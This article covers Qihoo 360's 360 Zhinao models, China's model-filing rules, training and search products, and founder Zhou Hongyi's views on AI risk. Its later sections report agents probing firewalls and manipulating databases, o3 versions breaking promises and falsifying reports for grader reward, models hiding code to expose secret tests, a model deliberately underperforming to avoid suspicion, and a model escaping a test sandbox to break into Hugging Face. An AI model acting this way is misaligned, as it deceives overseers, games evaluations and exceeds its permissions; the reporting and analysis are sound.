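# 360 Zhinao: Qihoo 360's language model and Zhou Hongyi's case for AI security

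## Qihoo 360 and the approval of its model in 2023

360 Zhinao (360智脑) is a family of large language models from Qihoo 360, a Chinese company best known for its antivirus software. The name, also written in English as "360 Smart Brain" or "360 Brain", covers both the models and the assistant built on them. Qihoo 360 opened the assistant to the Chinese public in September 2023, weeks after new rules for such services took effect, and later used the models in its search engine and browser. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, promotes 360 Zhinao as the model of a security company and often speaks about the risks of AI and China's race with the United States.

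A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), one at a time. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions improve. This first stage produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions and good answers to produce a chat model. Neither stage guarantees that the model's output is true or that a government permits it. The Chinese rules of 2023 deal mostly with whether the output is permitted.

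### The company and its founder

Zhou was born in Hubei province in 1970 and worked in search before moving into security. In 1998 he founded 3721, which sold Chinese-language keywords that people could use instead of Roman-alphabet web addresses. Yahoo bought it in 2004 for $120 million and put him in charge of its Chinese operation. He and Qi Xiangdong founded Qihoo 360 in 2005. Its best-known products are the antivirus program 360 Safeguard and the 360 Secure Browser, and it also runs a search engine. The company trades in Shanghai as 360 Security Technology.

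In 2010, the software company Rising accused Qihoo 360 of installing a backdoor, a hidden way into users' computers. Qihoo 360 won the lawsuit that followed. In 2012, users reported that a "high-risk" patch in 360 Safeguard forced the company's browser onto their machines, and the company acknowledged that the patch was not an official Microsoft one.

Despite its name, 360 Security Technology earned most of its 2023 revenue outside security. Its annual report for that year, *2023 年年度报告*, gives revenue of 9.06 billion yuan. About half, 4.52 billion, came from internet advertising and services, and 1.77 billion, under a fifth, came from security and related work. Revenue had fallen two years running, and the company lost 492 million yuan in 2023 after losing 2.2 billion in 2022. It blamed video platforms for its weak advertising business. By its own count, 470 million people a month still used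 its security products on personal computers, and 411 million used its browser and start pages. Its large audience and shrinking advertising income gave it good reason to want a language model, regardless of its views on AI security.

### From the first announcement to the June test

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Around February 2023, Qihoo 360 disclosed that it was developing something similar, according to Li, who covered the company for the business news site Jiemian. An in-house model, 360GPT, followed in March. On 26 April, Zhou publicly demonstrated 360 Smart Brain. According to the World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023), a short and admiring profile, this was a set of products built on 360GPT, and the company was already testing it in its search engine. At the time, Zhou saw online software for small and medium-sized businesses as the open part of the market.

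On 16 May the company announced a partnership with Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, to develop a second model, 360GLM, alongside its in-house model. 360 Yifang Cloud's *360 And Zhipu AI Achieving strategic cooperation*, a notice from a Qihoo 360 subsidiary, sets out the terms. Zhou modelled the partnership on that of Microsoft and OpenAI, in which one partner does the research and the other supplies engineering, products and customers. Zhipu had already built GLM-130B, which the notice describes as the only Asian model among 30 that a Stanford centre evaluated in late 2022. Qihoo 360 was to contribute search and browser users, training data and engineering. The in-house model and 360GLM were both in the 100-billion-parameter class, and the company intended to combine them in its applications without users noticing.

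In its annual report, the company later called 360 Zhinao self-developed, which fits 360GPT but not the jointly developed 360GLM. It is unclear how much of 360GLM went into the service that opened in September.

The first outside test came on 12 June, when a version named 360GPT-S2-V8 passed an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported that it was the first Chinese model to do so and listed the ten criteria:

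- generation and creation
- multi-turn dialogue
- coding
- logic and reasoning
- knowledge-based question answering
- reading comprehension
- text classification
- translation
- text rewriting
- producing images from text

CAICT called this an evaluation of "trustworthy" basic capabilities, but all ten items are skills, and none concerns how a model handles a harmful request. TechNode gave no scores, so the result shows only that the model passed across a range of skills. The company may have been first partly because it applied early. CAICT's working group on language models had vice chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu, which were all building their own models.

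Qihoo 360 held its launch event in Beijing within days. Zhou presented a digital twin of himself, which had a private knowledge base and, he said, his way of thinking. He called such "digital humans" the company's core innovation and promised to put the model into search and security products (Ma, 2023, *360 upped ante in AI large language model*). A state institute had already counted at least 79 Chinese language models by May. Individual users had to apply through the company's website for a place in a closed test.

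### What the filing requires

The law governing the service's public release changed in the summer of 2023. On 10 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which took effect on 15 August.

Under Article 2, the rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that only develops a model or uses one internally. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms.

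The Measures do not define that phrase. Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, advised clients in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* to read it broadly. In their experience, a service might qualify just because its audience was open-ended, or because users could post and comment. They also warned that calling a service a test version might not exempt it, especially once the number of testers grew. Qihoo 360 had been taking applications from testers since June, so it had reason to file promptly.

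The procedure that people now call "filing" a model (备案) grew out of Article 17. A later guide for companies, Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out how it works:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and gets a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, then prepares the papers and test accounts. The papers include a security assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
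3. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and submits again.
4. The provincial office passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical review.
5. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes.

Officials get one test account with the company's extra moderation switched on and another with it off, so they can see what the model itself produces and what the filters catch.

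Qihoo 360 went through an earlier, less settled version of this process. On 22 August 2023, Xie and Zhao wrote that no detailed rules yet existed for assessing generative AI. They reported that assessments were nonetheless substantial in practice, covering a company's organisation and staffing, data security, account management and content review.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a set of basic security requirements for generative AI services. It came too late to be applied to 360 Zhinao in September 2023, but it gives a more exact idea of what assessors look for. It lists 31 risks, with violations of "socialist core values" first and discrimination second. A provider needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. In sampled tests, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least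 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

English-language reports often confuse model filing with algorithm registration, which is older and less demanding. Algorithm registration began with 2022 rules on recommendation systems, such as those that rank news feeds, and regulators extended it to AI-generated content in January 2023. TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) covers the first list under that extension, which had 41 entries and came out in June, before the Interim Measures existed. A third procedure covers companies that build on someone else's filed model.

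| Procedure | Who uses it | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm registration (算法备案) | Providers of recommendation or content-generating algorithms that can sway the public | An online form, a self-assessment and a public description of how the algorithm works; for recommendation services, due within ten working days after the service starts |
| Model filing (大模型备案) | Providers of public generative AI services | A security assessment, provincial and national review, and tests of the model before launch |
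| Model registration (大模型登记) | Services that call an already filed model | A local procedure with no security assessment report |

By 31 October 2026 the register held 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones, according to Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

### The opening in September

The first approvals became public on 31 August 2023, and 360 Zhinao was not among them. The eight models that opened that day came from Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Baichuan, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Qihoo 360's partner Zhipu.

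Sources disagree about when 360 Zhinao opened to the public. Qian (2023), in *China’s IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public*, reported on 6 September that people had gained full access the day before, the same day iFlytek opened its Spark model. TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) dates the company's announcement of the opening to 20 September. The earlier date is much better supported, because Qian wrote one day after the event and TMTPost four months after it, and a report published on 6 September cannot describe an opening two weeks later. TMTPost may have picked up a later announcement.

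The company's annual report places 360 Zhinao in the "first batch" to pass the filing. Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023) put the number of approvals on 31 August at eleven rather than eight. Yicai Global's *Zheshang Securities* (2023) summarises a broker's note from the next day, which named 360 Zhinao, Spark and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as models that would also open. Nothing shows that these three account for the difference between eight and eleven. TMTPost dates the second batch to 4 November and includes in it another Qihoo 360 model, Qiyuan. 360 Zhinao therefore opened after the first eight and well before the second batch, so "first batch" is a fair description if it means the first round of approvals rather than only the first day.

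The company is less reliable on the total number of approved models. It reports that more than 40 had passed by October 2023, but TMTPost gives that total for late January 2024, after two further batches of approvals.

The CAC published its list of filed services on 2 April 2024, giving each model's name, filing entity, territory and number. Each number identifies a service that the regulator has allowed, and the list includes no grades.

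Officials mainly assessed how a service handled content. Article 4 of the Interim Measures first bans services from generating content that involves incitement to subvert the state or split the country, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography or false information. It then covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and other people's rights. Providers must also take "effective measures" to make their output more accurate, but the Measures set no minimum standard for accuracy, reasoning or coding, so a weak model with good filters could pass.

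The Measures also contain no test of whether a model can break into a computer system, deceive its users or pursue a goal against their wishes. Qihoo 360 sells its model on security, so these are the questions a user would most want answered, and the approval of September 2023 is close to no evidence on them either way. The approval is decent evidence that the company had completed the required paperwork and could keep banned content out of most answers. Under Article 19, the authorities can also inspect a service after approval and require its provider to explain the training data and how the algorithm works.

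### The December assessment

On 22 December 2023, 360 Zhinao was also among the first four models to pass what the company called China's first official assessment of whether large models conform to standards. The results came out at a meeting of the AI branch of the national committee for information technology standards. Gelonghui's *360 Smart Brain 4.0 function can cover all scenarios* (2024), which relays a company statement to investors, gives this date and describes the model, by then in version 4.0, as having 100 billion parameters.

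Qihoo 360 was helping to shape AI standards in the same year that its model became one of the first four to pass this test. The company says in its annual report that an institute of the industry ministry had made it leader of the large-model group within the national effort on AI standards. The pass still has some value, and it looks like stronger evidence than the June test because it came from a standards body and only four models had passed. But being one of the first four is a poor guide to how 360 Zhinao compared with the dozens of Chinese models that had not yet taken the test.

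## How the model was trained and used in search

Qihoo 360 has published much more about its small models than about the one it opened to the public in September 2023. The fullest account, the 360Zhinao Team's *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024), covers only models with 7 billion parameters, while the company said the version it was running at the end of 2023 had 100 billion. The report is good evidence of how the company's engineers prepare data and train a model, but weaker evidence about the public service. Some of the work clearly carried over, since the team's reinforcement learning code could handle models of about 100 billion parameters.

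### From web pages to training text

Web pages supplied 63.33% of the training text. Code made up 9.25%, mathematics 7.31% and books 6.20%, with smaller shares of patents, academic papers and encyclopaedias. The web pages needed the most work, because so much of a typical page is menus, advertisements and text copied from elsewhere. The team cut them down in stages:

1. Preparation removed 12.66% of the data. The team dropped blacklisted sites, kept sites that reviewers had approved by hand, and rated the rest on their registration status, authority and past quality. It also removed exact copies, pages in unwanted languages and pages that matched a list of sensitive keywords.
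2. Cleaning removed 53.65%. One classifier looked for junk paragraphs. Another, trained on 60,000 hand-labelled samples, scored the quality of what was left. Simple pattern rules replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with a placeholder.
3. Document deduplication removed 15.40%. The team gave each document a short fingerprint, built so that similar documents get similar fingerprints, which makes near-copies easy to find.

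If each percentage applies to what the previous stage left, about 34% of the original web text survived all three.

The team then removed repetition inside documents. It counted how often each sentence appeared and kept only the square root of that number of copies. This rule would reduce a copyright notice that appeared 10,000 times to 100 copies and keep a sentence that appeared once. It therefore removes the largest share of boilerplate.

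To test such rules with little compute, the team trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, half from a fixed mixture and half from the data under test. For repeated paragraphs, deleting 30% of the copies worked best, raising the average score after fine-tuning from 47.92 to 53.04, compared with 52.33 for deleting 50%. The team calls the benefit of the sentence rule unequivocal, but the evidence is weaker than that. The average on the team's own test rose only from 20.57 to 21.21, and the average on OpenCompass, a public set of benchmarks, fell from 33.80 to 32.94. The team had already found OpenCompass unstable for models this small, which is a fair reason to discount the fall, but a gain of 0.64 points is also weak evidence.

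The final corpus, from the web and all other sources, came to 3.4 trillion tokens.

### Turning the base model into a chat model

In early 2023 the team added every batch of labelled examples and every open dataset it could get, and the model kept improving. By the middle of the year it had over 10 million prompt-and-answer pairs, too many to clean or correct repeatedly. The team grouped the pairs by source, rated a sample from each source by hand and threw out the weak sources. It then trained a version of 360Zhinao to label the remaining examples by category and difficulty, so that people could prune and rewrite them. When the 7-billion-parameter models came out in April 2024, about 600,000 examples remained, under 6% of the peak.

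Less than 5% of these examples were in English, but adding good English ones improved results even on a purely Chinese test. The team guessed that learning to follow instructions in one language helps in all of them. For arithmetic, the examples taught the model to write a short Python program for a separate interpreter to run, because the team did not trust a model this size to do the calculations itself.

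The team also trained reward models, which score answers to a prompt and are meant to predict which answer a person would prefer. The training data were more than 1.5 million pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. On pairs held back for testing, the reward models gave the preferred answer the higher score 70% to 75% of the time, and larger models did better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

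Reinforcement learning then adjusts a chat model so that its answers score higher. This improved results on general tasks only slightly. It helped more with translation and with calling software functions, where the team could add exact rules to the reward model's score, such as a penalty for mixing Chinese and English in a translation. The released chat model with the shortest context window came from ordinary fine-tuning on examples, so the reward models probably mattered more inside the company, where engineers used them to compare versions, choose between answers and filter training data.

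### Stretching the context window

The team trained the base model on passages of 4,096 tokens and released chat models with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 360,000 tokens. The largest window holds around 500,000 Chinese characters, and Qihoo 360 (2024) described it as the longest of any Chinese open model at the time.

The method relies on how the model keeps track of word order. 360Zhinao uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which takes the vectors the model compares when it relates one token to another, splits them into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For pair number *i* at position *m*, the angle is

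*m* × *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vector and *b* is a constant called the base. Pairs with a low *i* turn quickly and separate neighbouring tokens. Pairs with a high *i* turn slowly and register long distances. A model trained on 4,096 tokens has only ever seen small angles on its slowest pairs, so position 360,000 would produce angles it had never met.

The team raised the base from 10,000 to 50 million. This slows the slowest pairs by a factor of several thousand, so in those pairs position 360,000 gets an angle that a position below 100 previously had. The fastest pairs hardly change, so the model can still tell neighbouring positions apart.

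To teach the model to use the new angles, the team first trained it on about 5 billion more tokens in passages of 32,000 tokens, then fine-tuned it on long examples. The team had few human-written examples for the 360,000-token version, so it generated more by asking questions about sets of documents and about separate parts of one long document.

On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the 32,000-token model averaged 45.18, just ahead of ChatGLM3-6B-32k at 44.62. The 360,000-token model averaged only 39.25. About three quarters of the difference between the two 360 models came from code completion, where the team blamed the lower score on a lack of code in the last stage of training. The score for answering questions about a single document was also lower, at 52.82 compared with 57.18.

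In a second test, the model must find one fact hidden in a very long text. The 360,000-token model scored 100% when the fact was a "magic number" for a random city. But the team found that models with perfect scores on this version could still fail the original one, where the hidden sentence is about things to do in San Francisco and the surrounding essays discuss Silicon Valley. A perfect score on the number test is therefore poor evidence that a model can use everything in its context window.

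### How it compared in 2024

On general benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model came third on average among the 15 small open models in the team's table. These are its scores beside those of its closest rivals:

| Model | Average | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | MMLU (English exams) | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 58.67 | 67.00 | 62.80 | 61.00 | 44.50 |
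| InternLM2-7B | 58.01 | 65.70 | 65.50 | 70.60 | 41.50 |
| 360Zhinao-7B | 56.15 | 74.11 | 67.44 | 53.83 | 35.98 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.12 | 73.57 | 62.15 | 54.36 | 53.05 |

The average covers eleven tests, but the table in the report shows only nine. Qihoo 360's download page for the model, *360Zhinao-7B-Base*, lists the other two scores, 43.95 on BBH (a set of reasoning problems) and 78.59 on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

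360Zhinao had the best C-Eval and MMLU scores of all 15 models, but was clearly behind on maths and code. Its training data may partly explain its strength on exams. The team loosened its cleaning rules to avoid accidentally deleting exam papers, which is a sensible way to teach exam knowledge. To save computation, it also didn't remove benchmark questions from the training data during its experiments, reasoning that low levels of overlap do little harm. This doesn't show that the scores are inflated, but the half-point lead over Qwen1.5 on C-Eval is too small to mean much.

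The report contains no safety evaluation. Filtering out keywords, personal data and violent or pornographic sites limits what the model learns from, but doesn't establish how the finished model responds to harmful requests. The omission matters more for the downloadable models than for the public service, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the company checking prompts and answers. The 2023 approval covered the service, where the company can make those checks. The company later published research on safety training.

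### Search and the browser

A language model lacks information from after its training, and it can generate false information. In 2023 Qihoo 360 argued that a search engine could help with both problems by updating and correcting the model's knowledge. Huanqiu (2023), a Chinese news site, published this argument and described the company as the owner of China's second-largest search engine.

An AI search engine finds passages that might answer a question, ranks them, and has a language model write an answer from the best ones. In May 2024 Qihoo 360 released a model for each of the first two steps.

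Qihoo 360's *360Zhinao-search* describes the retrieval model, which turns the question and each passage into separate vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Because the passages don't depend on the question, a search engine can compute their vectors in advance, which keeps this step fast. The model averaged 75.05 over eight Chinese retrieval tasks, on a measure that rewards placing relevant passages high in the first ten results. That was the top score on the leaderboard, by 0.08 points, and the model led on three of the eight tasks in the company's table. The company removed the leaderboard's test questions from its training data.

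Reranking is a slower, more thorough step in which a model with 1.8 billion parameters processes the question and a passage together and scores the pair, so it is practical only for a short list. Qihoo 360's *360Zhinao-1.8B-Reranking* reports an average of 70.13 on the Chinese reranking leaderboard, first by 0.13 points. The company fine-tuned this model only on the four datasets that make up the leaderboard. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would sort results for ordinary searches, and neither release includes results from the company's own search users.

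The use of the long-context models in the company's AI browser is better documented, because the 360Zhinao Team describes it. The 360,000-token model could read a whole document at once but was too slow for live requests, so the company ran it offline and stored the results. For live requests it used the 32,000-token model, which split a very long document into chunks, processed them in parallel and then worked on the combined results. A 300,000-token document, for example, might be split into ten chunks, with a summary of each combined into a final summary. Users got summaries, mind maps and answers in a reasonable time, but this method can miss a connection between two distant chunks if neither partial summary mentions it. The browser's translation feature also used a model that had improved with reinforcement learning.

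### From 360 AI Search to Nano AI Search

The company's first product of this kind was 360 AI Search. Outside figures on its use are scarce, and most come through stockbrokers' reports. According to a brokerage note on Futu, AIwatch.ai, which tracks traffic to AI products, ranked it third among Chinese AI products in April 2024, with visits up 1,300% from March. The note does not give the number of visits, and growth this steep usually starts from a low base.

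Sun and Huang (2024), in *2024 上半年全球 AI 应用成绩单*, used data from the trackers Similarweb and Data.ai and singled out 360 AI Search for its data processing and indexing. They expected established search companies to have an advantage because those companies already held the data. Minsheng Securities (2024) used another tracker, Aicpb.com, and named 360 AI Search among the AI search sites that were taking a growing share of visits. These reports make it likely that 360 AI Search had a real audience in 2024, but they don't show how many people kept using it.

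On 27 November 2024 the company launched Nano Search, later known as Nano AI Search, as a mobile app. Sun (2024), in *Qihoo 360 Group Launches AI-powered "Nano Search" App*, reported Zhou's complaint that traditional search engines match keywords badly and return information of uneven quality. The app's rivals included Baidu, Alibaba's Quark and the American company Perplexity. The company wanted users to search, then learn, write and create in the same app. Pandaily's *The First Day of Nano Search’s Launch Had Over 1 Million Visits* names no source for the figure in its title. It also reports that the app ranked 30th in one category of Apple's store the next afternoon.

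A survey the following year suggests that this early interest did not make Nano AI Search a leader. LeadLeo (2025), a Chinese research firm, asked 342 people about AI search. The best-known products were ByteDance's Doubao, ChatGPT and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and 82.5% of respondents used Doubao. Nano AI Search appeared outside this leading group. The survey is at best a rough guide to the market, because the sample is small and three quarters of respondents also still used ordinary search engines.

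### Zhinao2 and Zhinao3

The company released a second generation of its 7-billion-parameter model on 18 November 2024, nine days before Nano Search. Qihoo 360's *360Zhinao2-7B-Base* gives the training total as 10.1 trillion tokens, three times the earlier figure. The last 100 billion tokens contained a higher share of good-quality text. The company then fine-tuned the model on 500,000 examples. After that, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and further training pushed the model towards the best.

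Zhinao2 had the highest average score on five Chinese tests, with 71.74 against 71.58 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Over all 22 tests it averaged 70.61, behind Zhipu's GLM4-9B at 73.11 and Qwen2.5-7B at 71.78. It scored 46.54 on BBH, the lowest of the seven models compared. Its long-context versions also trailed GLM4-9B and InternLM2.5-7B on most of the tests the company reported, so 360 had lost its early lead in long-context performance.

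Zhinao3 followed on 14 April 2025, with the same architecture and 700 billion more tokens of training. In *360Zhinao3* (2025), Qihoo 360 credits the improvement mainly to better data. The average rose to 74.83, the highest in the table. The BBH score jumped to 73.74, which accounted for over a quarter of the gain. The six rival models were the same ones as in November, so the comparison was with the previous year's competition.

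The release also included a reasoning model, 360Zhinao3-7B-O1.5, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering. It scored 54.2 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The company had already applied the same training method, Light-R1, to a model that DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen. According to the company's own table, that version scored 59.1 and also did better than 360Zhinao3-7B-O1.5 on the 2025 competition and a set of hard science questions.

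### Other companies' models under the Zhinao name

By 2026 the company was selling access to models through a platform called SmartBrain API, and a model sold as 360 Zhinao was no longer necessarily Qihoo 360's own. In April the platform's 360 Zhinao page, Qihoo 360's *360智脑*, offered three models, each named for a pairing of an in-house model with DeepSeek-V3 or Alibaba's Qwen-plus. One called the in-house 360gpt-pro first and switched to Qwen-plus when capacity ran short. A May listing, Qihoo 360's *360zhinao-turbo-doubao-seed-1-8* (2026), added a combination with ByteDance's Doubao.

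At the end of November, Qihoo 360's *360zhinao-pro-qwen-plus* offered a "virtual model" that chose whichever of 360gpt-pro and Qwen-plus would do better. 360gpt-pro, the in-house model, cost 2 yuan per million input tokens and 5 yuan per million output tokens, and had a context window of about 32,000 tokens. Qwen-plus cost less, at 0.8 and 2 yuan, and had a context window of a million tokens.

Qihoo 360's listing for *360zhinao-search-summary* describes a model specially for summarising search results, but the only provider on the page was ByteDance, with Doubao-1.5-pro. The company sold this service to developers, and its own search app may have used a different model. Still, Qihoo 360 had the most obvious reason to build its own model for summarising search results.

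By May 2026, Qihoo 360's recent releases on the model-sharing site Hugging Face were mostly tools for images and retrieval, and none was a new general language model. The company's *RzenEmbed* extends its retrieval work to documents that mix text and pictures.

### The turn to agents

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Zhou said that AI was moving from the large-model stage to the agent stage, according to Jiemian's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026). An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

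Later that month, the company launched Nano Work, its own agent platform for businesses. A user states a goal, and the platform divides the work among several specialised agents and picks a suitable model for each task. According to ITBear's *360发布企业智能体平台“纳米Work”，首批用户获1亿Token试用额度*, the company had first tried OpenClaw and other agents in more than 1,000 of its own business tasks. It collected over 56,000 pieces of feedback and went through 166 versions in five months. It offered each early user 100 million free tokens and promised to help 1,000 small companies adopt the product. All of these figures come from the company, and none of them measures how often the agents finish a job correctly.

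In TMTPost's October 2026 interview *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, Zhou explained why Nano Work did not copy OpenClaw's design. OpenClaw could download any software and use any permission to reach its goal. Inside the company's network, he said, it had probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases. Nano Work instead runs agents in isolated cloud environments and limits what they can access.

In the same interview, Zhou said that the company does not compete on base models and has chosen to focus on agent platforms and AI security. He had launched 360 Zhinao in 2023 as a rival to the large general models, and the company was still releasing new 7-billion-parameter base models in April 2025. By the time of the interview, the company's platform was already sending some requests for 360 Zhinao to Alibaba and ByteDance.

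## Zhou's argument about AI risk and the products he offers against it

Within weeks of opening 360 Zhinao to the public, Zhou was promoting it as an answer to the dangers of AI. On 13 October 2023, he told a computer security conference that safety was the biggest obstacle to using large models in industry. According to Sina Science and Technology News, he said the short-term risks involved the model itself and included attacks on it, poor protection of data and harmful output. The medium-term risks, in his view, came from people who misuse models, for example to fake a face or voice in a fraud, and the long-term risk was that a more powerful AI would threaten human survival.

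The company's answer was that models should be "safe, benevolent, trustworthy and controllable" (安全、向善、可信、可控). In practice, the four principles meant roughly this:

- "Safe" covered protecting the model, its network and its data, both in training and in use.
- "Benevolent" covered content. The company planned a small specialised model that would help train the large one and monitor its output.
- "Trustworthy" covered accuracy, with search results supplying and correcting the model's knowledge.
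- "Controllable" covered action. An agent framework would connect the model to tools and also limit what it could do with them.

Most of this deals with the short-term risks, and none of it explains how to contain a system that could threaten human survival. The company also packaged the protections to sell to other firms as a "security butler" for large models. Zhou argued that specialised models inherit the safety problems of the base model, which was a reason to build them on 360 Zhinao. The company built its own security model this way and first released it in August 2023. Huanqiu's *报告:360安全大模型行业第一,稳站唯一AI实战应用企业* (2024) describes the model as 360 Zhinao trained further on the company's records of attacks, vulnerabilities and viruses.

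### The argument of October 2026

In 2023 Zhou had presented the agent framework partly as a way to restrain models. By 2026 agents were his main reason for alarm. In TMTPost's October 2026 interview, he based his case on four developments:

1. Models have become agents. A model alone can invent facts in an essay, which Zhou considers tolerable. An agent can press buttons and, through the software of factories and cities, act on the physical world.
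2. AI finds vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit, faster and more cheaply than people do, and finds some that people miss. His example is Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. An attacker has to find a flaw first, and a coding agent can then easily write the attack.
3. Hacking skill can be copied. A human hacker who scores 100 is rare and needs sleep, but an attacker could run 1,000 copies of an agent that scores 80.
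4. AI may improve itself. Zhou admits that nobody has a mature method, but says that OpenAI and Anthropic report progress. He compares AI to viruses, which people can't eliminate because they keep evolving.

Zhou concludes only that AI now has great destructive power. He then gives three ways it could go wrong: criminals could misuse it, it could make random errors because it calculates probabilities instead of following fixed rules, or it could pursue a goal so strongly that it harms people along the way. He worries most about the third, because he thinks defenders can block misuse and partly anticipate random errors.

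Zhou's explanation starts with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. An agent also needs a goal to be useful, and he says that a strong enough goal overrides any moral training. He compares this to respectable people looting a supermarket within a week of losing power and supplies. If an agent takes ten steps to finish a job, one of them might conflict with human interests. In his view, all of today's models tend to use any means to reach their goals, and they don't need consciousness to do so.

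Zhou says that loss of control (失控) is certain, but that the harm it causes is not. An escaped pet mouse is only a loss to its owner, while an escaped tiger is dangerous. In the interview, he said that today's agents probably would not cause very serious damage.

He uses the term broadly. Tsinghua University's glossary *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing and distinguished two senses. In the first, a system doesn't follow its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people can no longer manage it. An agent that deletes the wrong file has failed in the first sense, but its owner can still switch it off. Zhou's case for certainty is about failures like this one, while the talk of tigers suggests an AI that people can no longer switch off.

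### From certain failure to likely catastrophe

Some failures are close to inevitable even if Zhou's theory of goals is wrong. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on each task, independent of the other tasks. Over 100,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or more than 99.99%. The calculation is the same whether the failures come from random errors or the pursuit of goals, and it would also apply to human employees.

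For a failure to become a catastrophe, the agent must have access to something it can badly damage, people must fail to stop it in time, and the damage must be hard to repair. Zhou's points about tools and copied hacking skill are reasons to think each condition is more likely, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are to occur together. He makes a strong case that some failures are inevitable but gives little reason to believe that catastrophe is likely, which he doesn't quite claim.

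His claim about reinforcement learning is easier to test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. It tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers used invented documents to separate them. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.

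Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the shares that broke it:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had become much more sensitive to what the grader rewards, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The 87% was also close to the late version's rate before it had trained on any of the invented documents. These results support Zhou so far, because more reinforcement learning went with a greater willingness to deceive for reward.

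But the 9% doesn't fit his account well. If the model simply did whatever would finish the task, the documents about honesty should have made little difference. It seems instead to have done what the grader would approve of, which can favour honesty. This tendency also grew unevenly. It rose on average across 14 coding tests that measured only programming style, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones.

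The experiment can't show that moral training fails, because these versions of o3 had received no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also review more relevant cases, which indicate that this kind of cheating persists in some of the most advanced models. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Mythos model obtained answers it wasn't authorised to see, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

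"Every model" is still too strong. On one choice of programming style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shifted by 2. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, the shifts were 86 and 15 points respectively. The tendency depends heavily on the model and its training, so developers can probably reduce it.

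Zhou's own evidence is anecdotal. He says that in the company's safety tests, an agent that found the answers in another folder would always use them to cheat. This story and the one about OpenClaw probing the company's firewall are plausible given the published cases, but without the number of runs, the instructions or the model names, readers can't tell how often agents behave this way.

The best-known case outside the company came in July 2026. According to *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), a video programme from the Communist Party journal Qiushi, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Some people took this as a sign that AI had awakened, and others as a publicity stunt. Newport says in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the system was simply trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, and that the server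 it broke into held the answers. Zhou similarly says the recent American failures came from systems chasing scores. He thinks the danger is real but the American accounts are exaggerated. The incident is good evidence for his account of goals, since the model attacked a real company to pass a test.

### Using models to govern models

Zhou proposes using AI against AI, which he calls "using models to govern models" (以模治模). The small monitoring model of 2023 was an early version. He now argues that attackers will always get in, that human defenders are too slow, and that only other AI systems can fight an AI that is out of control.

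The slogan covers two jobs. One is defending computer networks against attackers who use AI, for which the company's main products are Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. The other is supervising a customer's own models and agents, which is the job relevant to Zhou's worry about goals.

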